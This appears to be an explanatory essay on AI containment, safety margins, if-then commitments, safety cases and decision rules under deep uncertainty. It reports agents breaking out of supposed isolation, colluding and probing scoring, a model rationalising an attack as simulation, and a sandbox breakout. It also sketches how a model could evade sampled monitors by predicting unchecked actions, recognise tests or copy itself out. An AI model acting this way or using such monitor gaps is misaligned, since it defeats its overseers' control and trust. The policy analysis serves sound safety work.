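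Anthropic breaks the risk down into the probability that a model is misaligned in some way, the harm this would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. A limited ability to act covertly helps keep both the probability and the unprevented share low. If a misaligned model would give itself away, the absence of serious misbehaviour so far is good evidence that the model is not misaligned. Monitors would also probably notice if a misaligned model started to cause harm. Both arguments would be weaker if the model could hide well. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the claim of limited covert ability were false.

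Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause harm would probably have to make several attempts, and that monitors would catch at least one. This argument depends on how capable the model is. One of Anthropic's monitors checks a 25% sample of potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents. Suppose it detects half of the harmful actions in its sample. Each attempt then has a 12.5% chance of being caught, and the chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts is 1 − 0.875²⁰, or 93%. If the model needs only one attempt, the chance is 12.5%. If it can predict which actions no monitor will check and takes only those, the chance is zero. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring.

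The report lists four limitations. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Their capabilities and dispositions may change suddenly with scale. They may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts, where it could be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* adds that, according to Anthropic, models may understand its monitoring better than its researchers believe.

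It is also becoming harder to measure the level of capability that containment has to withstand. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it is less confident in an assessment of Model 2 than it was in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability.

### When isolation failed in 2026

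Two sets of incidents in 2026 showed that developers had wrongly believed certain systems were isolated. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

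Anthropic then searched its own records. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

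Anthropic's models needed no surprising capability to reach the internet, because the connection was already open. The OpenAI case is harder to classify, but communication among hundreds of agents is closer to an unexpected capability. Checking configurations more carefully would reduce failures like Anthropic's, and a developer could count how often they happened. But those checks and counts would not show what a more capable system might be able to do in a correctly configured sandbox.

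Faulty setup doesn't explain everything that Anthropic's models did. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz quotes a critic who complains that the company told Congress the misconfiguration was the best explanation, then retreated from that claim. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a failure of operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A letter from Representative Casar's office cites an example from Anthropic's account. Mythos 5 correctly recognised that an action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

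In a separate incident at AISI, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so no barrier around the model had failed.

Anthropic found its first three incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. A company that tests on this scale has to expect rare events when it designs barriers. Even if a set of barriers failed only once in a million runs, there would be a 13% chance of at least one failure in 141,000 runs.

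Anthropic's first search also missed a set of transcripts, so the company did not find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged. The search found no further cases of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, although a search that relies on Claude could miss whatever Claude tends to overlook.

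A barrier can also be switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the chats went unfiltered for eleven months. A filter's failure rate in tests applies only while the filter is on.

### Why Anthropic raised its rating

In April 2026, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low", but higher than before. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from a related model as very low. The August report raised the overall rating to "low", which Anthropic later attributed to its "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures".

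The company thought its original arguments probably still supported "very low", but it sensibly changed the rating to allow for being wrong. The incidents don't show that Claude has strong covert capabilities, but a model doesn't need them to go undetected if nobody is checking what it does. The Casar letter points out that Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months.

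Mowshowitz would have chosen "medium", but he doubts that the ratings have strict definitions, so it is hard to say how far apart he and Anthropic are. He also reports that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. METR's agreement adds only modest support. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their review was fairly brief and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence but could not check the evidence itself.

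### Limiting access whatever the tests show

A developer can limit an agent's connections and permissions without first estimating how capable it is. Similarly, people who can't predict the size of a flood can build their houses on a hill. This protects them from both small and large floods, although they have to give up the flat land by the river.

The imaginary hospital agent, for instance, could draft orders for medicines but have no means of placing them. If it drafts 300 orders a day and a pharmacist spends two minutes checking each, the hospital needs ten hours of a pharmacist's time every day. The hospital may let the agent place routine orders itself, which gives the agent more power. Even if the pharmacist checks everything, a persuasive agent could mislead them, so this barrier depends partly on the agent's capability.

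Complete isolation depends much less on a known limit on capability. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss sealing a superintelligence in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, and note that this would mean giving up the system's enormous potential benefits. A system that designs a new drug is useless if nobody can read the design. Once someone reads it, they need to judge whether it is safe to follow.

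Nick Bostrom also proposed "stunting" a system by running it on poor hardware or with limited data, which makes it less useful. Another of his proposals is to install "tripwires" that shut the system down when it becomes too dangerous. A tripwire barely reduces the system's usefulness until it goes off, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as dangerous, and the system must not be able to avoid the trigger.

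Mowshowitz argues that developers should assume an AI system can escape its sandbox, and says Anthropic mostly does so for agents working inside the company. A developer who assumes this has reason to limit what the system could reach after escaping. If the sandbox runs on a computer that stores no passwords and no copy of the model's weights, a system that escapes has much less to use.

### How long a safety margin lasts

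A developer can also build containment for a system more capable than the tests suggest. This is worth doing, but the margin shrinks as models improve. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sandbox built for tasks four times as long as the present model can manage would have no margin left in a little over nine months.

A safety margin also protects only against a stronger version of the threat the designer measured. The Teton Dam in Idaho failed in 1976 while its reservoir was filling for the first time. Water seeped into the dam and washed it away from the inside, so a larger spillway would not have helped. Likewise, a sandbox with a large margin against hacking may have none against an agent that persuades an employee to open a connection.

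A safety margin means giving up some work that the system could have done safely. If a model seems able to manage a company's accounts but is allowed only to read them, the company still has to pay someone to make the payments. If the tests were right, that expense is unnecessary, but the company can't find that out without giving the model more access.

### Keeping harm reversible

When a developer can't rule out harm, it helps if people can undo it. A bank that holds an agent's payments for 24 hours can cancel a bad one during that time, whether the agent made an innocent mistake or planned a sophisticated fraud. The bank doesn't need to know how capable the agent is, so long as the agent can't release the money early. However, the hold also delays every honest payment by a day.

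The delay also has to be longer than the time it takes someone to notice a problem. A 24-hour hold would have been no use against an intrusion that went undetected for three months. But holding every payment for three months would make the agent nearly worthless, so a developer who wants shorter delays needs faster monitoring. Relying on monitoring again means assuming that the system can't hide what it is doing.

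Anthropic's report separates reversible threats from irreversible ones, and associates irreversible harm mainly with a model that copies itself to outside computers or keeps running inside the company without permission. A company can restore a damaged database from backups, but backups don't remove a copy of the model from someone else's computer. Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out, or that the harm would be limited if one did.

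A developer that limits access to a new model at first can still withdraw it. Anthropic first deployed Model 2 only internally, in parts of the company with better controls, and according to Axios had no plans in August to release it externally. Outside customers don't benefit from a model while only the developer's staff use it, and internal use has its own risks. A model that helps build its successors may affect them before anyone notices a problem, and switching it off would not undo those effects.

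## Setting thresholds and choosing policies without a reliable forecast

Developers and governments have to decide what to do about new AI systems even though nobody can give them a reliable upper limit on what those systems could achieve. In January 2017, researchers meeting at Asilomar in California drew up 23 principles for developing AI. In one of them, the "Capability Caution Principle", they advised people to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", because experts don't agree on how capable AI could become.

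For *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Conn (2017) asked several researchers about the principle. They generally agreed with it, but for different reasons. Roman Yampolskiy pointed out that cryptographers plan for the worst case, and said developers should likewise prepare for AI to become as capable as possible: "If we are wrong we will still be in great shape." Dan Weld of the University of Washington worried that the principle would distract people from likelier problems, such as job losses or a terrorist misusing an AI system. Guruduth Banavar of IBM supported it because he didn't want artificial limits on how advanced AI could be.

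Yampolskiy's advice goes further than the principle because it means assuming that there is no limit, rather than just declining to assume one. Even cryptographers assume some limits. They plan for an attacker who knows how the cipher works and can intercept every message, but not for one who can try 10⁷⁷ keys. Without such a limit, they could not design a usable cipher. A developer who prepared for unlimited capability would similarly have to decide not to build the system. If the system would have been harmless, the developer would have given up its benefits for nothing.

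### If-then commitments

Many developers have instead promised to strengthen their safeguards when a model reaches a certain capability threshold. Holden Karnofsky called such promises "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper. They work roughly as follows:

1. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help.
2. It chooses tests for this capability and decides which results would count as reaching the threshold.
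3. It runs the tests at set times, for example during training, before release and after release.
4. It states in advance which safeguards a model above the threshold will need.
5. It states what it will do if those safeguards aren't ready, such as pausing training.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes most of these steps in the policies of leading developers, including conditions for halting development and tests meant to bring out a model's full capabilities.

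*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains that when test results trigger safeguards, the tests work as tripwires, so nobody has to predict when a capability will arrive. But the developer still needs a rough idea of how fast models are improving in order to set the threshold. Suppose it tests every three months and needs six months to build the safeguards. A model could cross the threshold just after a test, so up to nine months could pass before the safeguards are ready. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it will grow almost fourfold in that time. The developer would have to set the threshold at about a quarter of the level it considers dangerous. If progress were twice as fast, the threshold would have to be about a fourteenth of that level.

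### When a developer cannot rule out a capability

A developer that acts only when tests prove a capability will do nothing while the evidence is unclear. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, it strengthens its safeguards unless it has good evidence that the model lacks the capability. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds at a task less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. Even then, the model might have failed deliberately or because of a poor choice of tools. The rule gives the developer a reason to test more thoroughly, because otherwise it has to pay for safeguards that may be unnecessary.

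OpenAI applied this rule to GPT-6 Astra. The company's Preparedness Framework sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before from preliminary tests and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent, including during training and testing.

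OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. These decisions resulted partly from the attack on Hugging Face, not only from the threshold. OpenAI also adopted a small-scale version of the "cannot rule out" rule for its most serious alerts. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

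By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to designate Astra as Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. While taking this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser's sandbox and took full control of an operating system.

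OpenAI restricted Astra's release accordingly. A small group of testers would get access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities first, followed by people doing defensive work through the Daybreak Blue programme. Other users would get a version with stronger safeguards.

Under the "cannot rule out" rule, OpenAI introduced stricter controls 25 days before it was ready to say the model needed them. This is a good argument for the rule, although one correct alarm doesn't show how many future alarms will be false. OpenAI applied a less demanding standard to the safeguards than to the capability, releasing Astra because it believed they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without ruling out their failure. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for prohibited help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, someone who tried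 ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other filters to stop some of those attempts, but it didn't publish an overall failure rate in the announcement.

### Rules that developers can rewrite

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them, or change what happens when a model crosses one. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that the company had dropped its flagship safety pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues write that the new version makes any slowdown conditional on rivals taking verifiable measures.

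A company has good reason to revise a threshold when new tests show that it was in the wrong place. Anthropic's change depended on what competitors were doing rather than on the model's capabilities. If a rival with weaker safeguards would take the lead, a pause by Anthropic might not make anyone safer. But outsiders then have to predict what the company will do from its view of its rivals as well as its test results.

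Anthropic has still slowed down voluntarily. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. According to *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), from the Greek news site InfoCom, the company also plans to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on later models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

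Developers' thresholds differ a good deal, and Mengesha and colleagues say that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. So a model that one company reports as above its threshold may be no more dangerous than a model that another company reports as below its own.

### Safety cases

An if-then commitment lets a developer continue unless its test results reach the threshold, whereas a safety case requirement stops the developer from continuing until it has made a convincing argument that doing so is safe. In some sketches of possible safety cases, Anthropic adopts AISI's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI*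 (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop and deploy.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system would not cause one even though it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

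A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability can no longer argue that its system is safe because it is unable to cause a catastrophe. It must then rely on control measures, which requires estimating what they must withstand, or on the system's disposition, which is hard to test if the system recognises tests. A safety case therefore doesn't improve anyone's forecast, but it does make ignorance a reason to stop, and it forces the developer to write down its assumptions so that others can challenge them. Anthropic says a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally establish an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

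On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The documentation would cover how the developer trains the model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors it. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

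Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's review process. A colleague from outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for gaps in it and writes a "dissent report", and the training team has to reply. Senior managers, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

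Giving each reviewer a veto makes it more likely that someone will block an unsafe run, but also that someone will block a safe one. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of approving an unsafe run and a 10% chance of blocking a safe one. If they judge independently, all three will approve an unsafe run 2.7% of the time, but at least one will block a safe run about 27% of the time. If they all trust the same faulty test, though, the chance that all three approve an unsafe run could be close to 30%.

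All these reviewers work for the company whose model they review. OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to check the evidence, which would help. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

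### Common limits based on log-perplexity

Thresholds and safety cases usually concern dangers already named. Jakub Pachocki's proposal for common limits could also cover capabilities that nobody has thought of, because it uses log-perplexity as one of its measures. Developers would agree not to go beyond a certain value until they had met a specific condition. Pachocki suggests, for example, that they might first need a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. They would then agree on another limit and condition.

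A developer can measure log-perplexity during training, so it could stop a run before testing the finished model. But if developers had to stop when log-perplexity fell to 0.70, a company could stop pre-training at 0.71 and make the model far more capable through post-training. Pachocki wants to combine log-perplexity with other measurements, which might detect such gains.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed two principles for shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is to limit how far AI can surpass people, with limits that can rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. They did not say what the initial limit should be or who would enforce it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας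 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, since they come from the company's private code.

Among other developers, Microsoft published a comparable figure for one of its models, but Anthropic had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the proposal. Anthropic had said it preferred tests of capabilities. It had also just gone public, and securities law restricted what it could publish until 14 December. Mowshowitz urged Google and other developers to publish their figures too. He reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, where they might agree on a common text and a way to check results.

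### Choosing a policy under deep uncertainty

Even with a threshold for when a developer should act, someone still has to choose the action. The usual method is to pick the policy with the highest expected benefit, which requires a probability for each outcome. Under deep uncertainty, people don't know these probabilities or can't agree on them, so researchers have developed methods that rely less on probabilities.

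The table compares three policies for a new AI system. The numbers are invented and show the benefit or loss to society in billions of dollars. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how much worse the policy does than the best policy for that future.

| Policy | System can gain little power | System can gain a lot of power | Extreme case: nobody can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 10 (0) | −20 (20) | −1,000 (1,000) |
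| Release to selected customers | 6 (4) | −4 (4) | −500 (500) |
| Do not release | 0 (10) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

If we leave out the extreme case for now, releasing the system to selected customers has the highest expected benefit when the chance that it can gain a lot of power is between 20% and 60%. An adviser who puts that chance at 25% and one who puts it at 55% can therefore recommend the same policy.

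Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND described in 2003, extends this idea. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, then revise it and test it again. They also agree on signposts, observations that would lead them to reconsider. Mengesha and colleagues report that planners have used this general approach for American defence and Dutch flood protection.

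Minimax regret, a simpler rule usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage, selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Without the extreme case, the largest regrets are 20 for releasing to everyone, 4 for releasing to selected customers and 10 for not releasing, so the rule selects release to selected customers. With the extreme case, the largest regrets are 1,000, 500 and 10, so the rule selects not releasing the system.

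Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so it gives this answer even if the extreme case has a one-in-a-trillion chance. If the only other possibility is that the system can gain little power, anyone who puts the chance of the extreme case below about 1.2% would expect more benefit from releasing the system to selected customers than from not releasing it.

Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which policy is best under the rule. In an example that again leaves out the extreme case, publishing the model's weights would bring a benefit of 30 if the system can gain little power and a loss of 100 if it can gain a lot. Publishing has a largest regret of 100, too high for it to be chosen. But it raises the best result in the low-power future to 30, which raises the largest regrets of the other policies to 20 for releasing to everyone, 24 for releasing to selected customers and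 30 for not releasing, so releasing to everyone is now the best policy under the rule.

Precaution gives the most weight to serious or irreversible harm. In the moderate form that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against such harm. A stricter version is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the table, that policy is to withhold the system, since the worst outcome of doing so is 0.

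Not releasing a system can also lead to an extreme outcome. Suppose there is a fourth future in which criminals attack with a rival company's model, and defenders badly need this one. The loss is 100 if everyone has the system, 200 if selected customers have it, and 1,000 if nobody does. Under both strict precaution and minimax regret, the best policy is now to release it to selected customers. The choice of policy under either rule can therefore depend on which disasters the analyst thought to include.

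This is a serious problem when nobody knows how bad the worst case could be. Analysts could count only disasters for which someone can describe a plausible route, but that would leave out the routes nobody has imagined. They could also look for a policy that makes the extreme case less harmful. Suppose the developer releases the system to selected customers but can withdraw it within hours, with results of 5, −3 and −8 in the table's three futures. This policy's largest regret is 8, lower than the 10 for not releasing. The −8 assumes that withdrawal would work, which it wouldn't if the system had already copied itself elsewhere.

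### Preparations that may suit many futures

Governments can prepare for a crisis without deciding how likely it is. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020. Mengesha and colleagues say Britain's preparations for it failed against COVID-19 because planners had not allowed for people spreading the disease without symptoms. Britain's national risk assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years ahead, and those with a chance below one in 100,000 a year.

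One proposal is to ask what a government would need to be able to do in a wide range of AI crises. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Even without an estimate of how likely this is, officials can ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether it would have the legal power to shut the computers down.

The team collected scenarios in four areas: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They varied the scenarios by combining yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. They then listed 65 things a government might need to do. For each, they asked whether it would help in a given scenario, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how effective it would be and what harm it might cause.

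They compared several ways of setting priorities, such as choosing measures that help in many scenarios without doing much harm, or choosing only those that could decide the outcome of a crisis. Getting institutions to respond quickly and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. From this they tentatively conclude that a government could begin some preparations before agreeing on how likely the dangers are or how much risk to accept. It could choose a lead agency for each kind of crisis now, and check its contacts with AI companies and allies.

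The exception was the rule that counted only decisive measures. Getting institutions to respond was decisive in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for restricting the use of a dangerous system. The other rules agree partly because they use the same ratings and some are stricter versions of others. Mengesha and colleagues had rated only 13 of the 65 measures, none more than twice, and they say the specific ranking is tentative.

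They also found that some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 measures at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a government that had prepared 11 might still fail. They judged that officials could improvise only one of the 13 during a crisis.

The method needs a good list of scenarios, even though it doesn't need probabilities. Of the 15 scenarios that once guided American emergency planning, 12 involved terrorism, so the plans favoured measures against terrorists. Giving every scenario equal weight doesn't avoid this bias, since a danger that appears in more scenarios counts for more.

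### The cost of caution and who decides

The "cannot rule out" rule will sometimes lead developers to apply safeguards to models that don't need them. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and says its safeguards sometimes block legitimate tasks, including defensive cybersecurity. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models have a dangerous capability, and that the rule triggers for all 10 and for 30 of the others. Three-quarters of the alarms would be false. If each false alarm costs $50 million, the total is $1.5 billion. That would be worth paying to prevent a $10 billion disaster, but not a $1 billion one.

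Developers can limit these drawbacks by matching the response to the evidence. OpenAI restricted its work with Astra without stopping all of it, and restarted its largest run on 28 August after introducing new security requirements. But as models approach perfect scores on the available tests, developers will be able to rule out fewer capabilities. If the rule eventually triggers for every new model, it will no longer help them decide which ones need the strongest safeguards.

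Competition adds to the cost of caution, because a company that pauses may lose customers to one that doesn't. According to InfoCom's report on his proposals, Amodei argues that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. If ten developers each had a 95% chance of keeping a promise, independently of one another, the chance that all ten would keep it would be about 60%.

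In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei therefore calls for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists his proposals, which include risk assessments before training, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. A law would remove much of the advantage of ignoring the rules, at least within one country. Amodei also wants the United States to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead.

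None of these rules determines how much risk is acceptable. A company that sets its own limit receives most of the profit from a successful model, while the public would bear much of the harm from a disaster. Altman says society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, according to Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight of advanced models, Business Standard reports.

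Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban would take the decision to build such AI away from companies and bind all of them equally. But to enforce it before such AI existed, officials would still have to judge which planned systems people could control.
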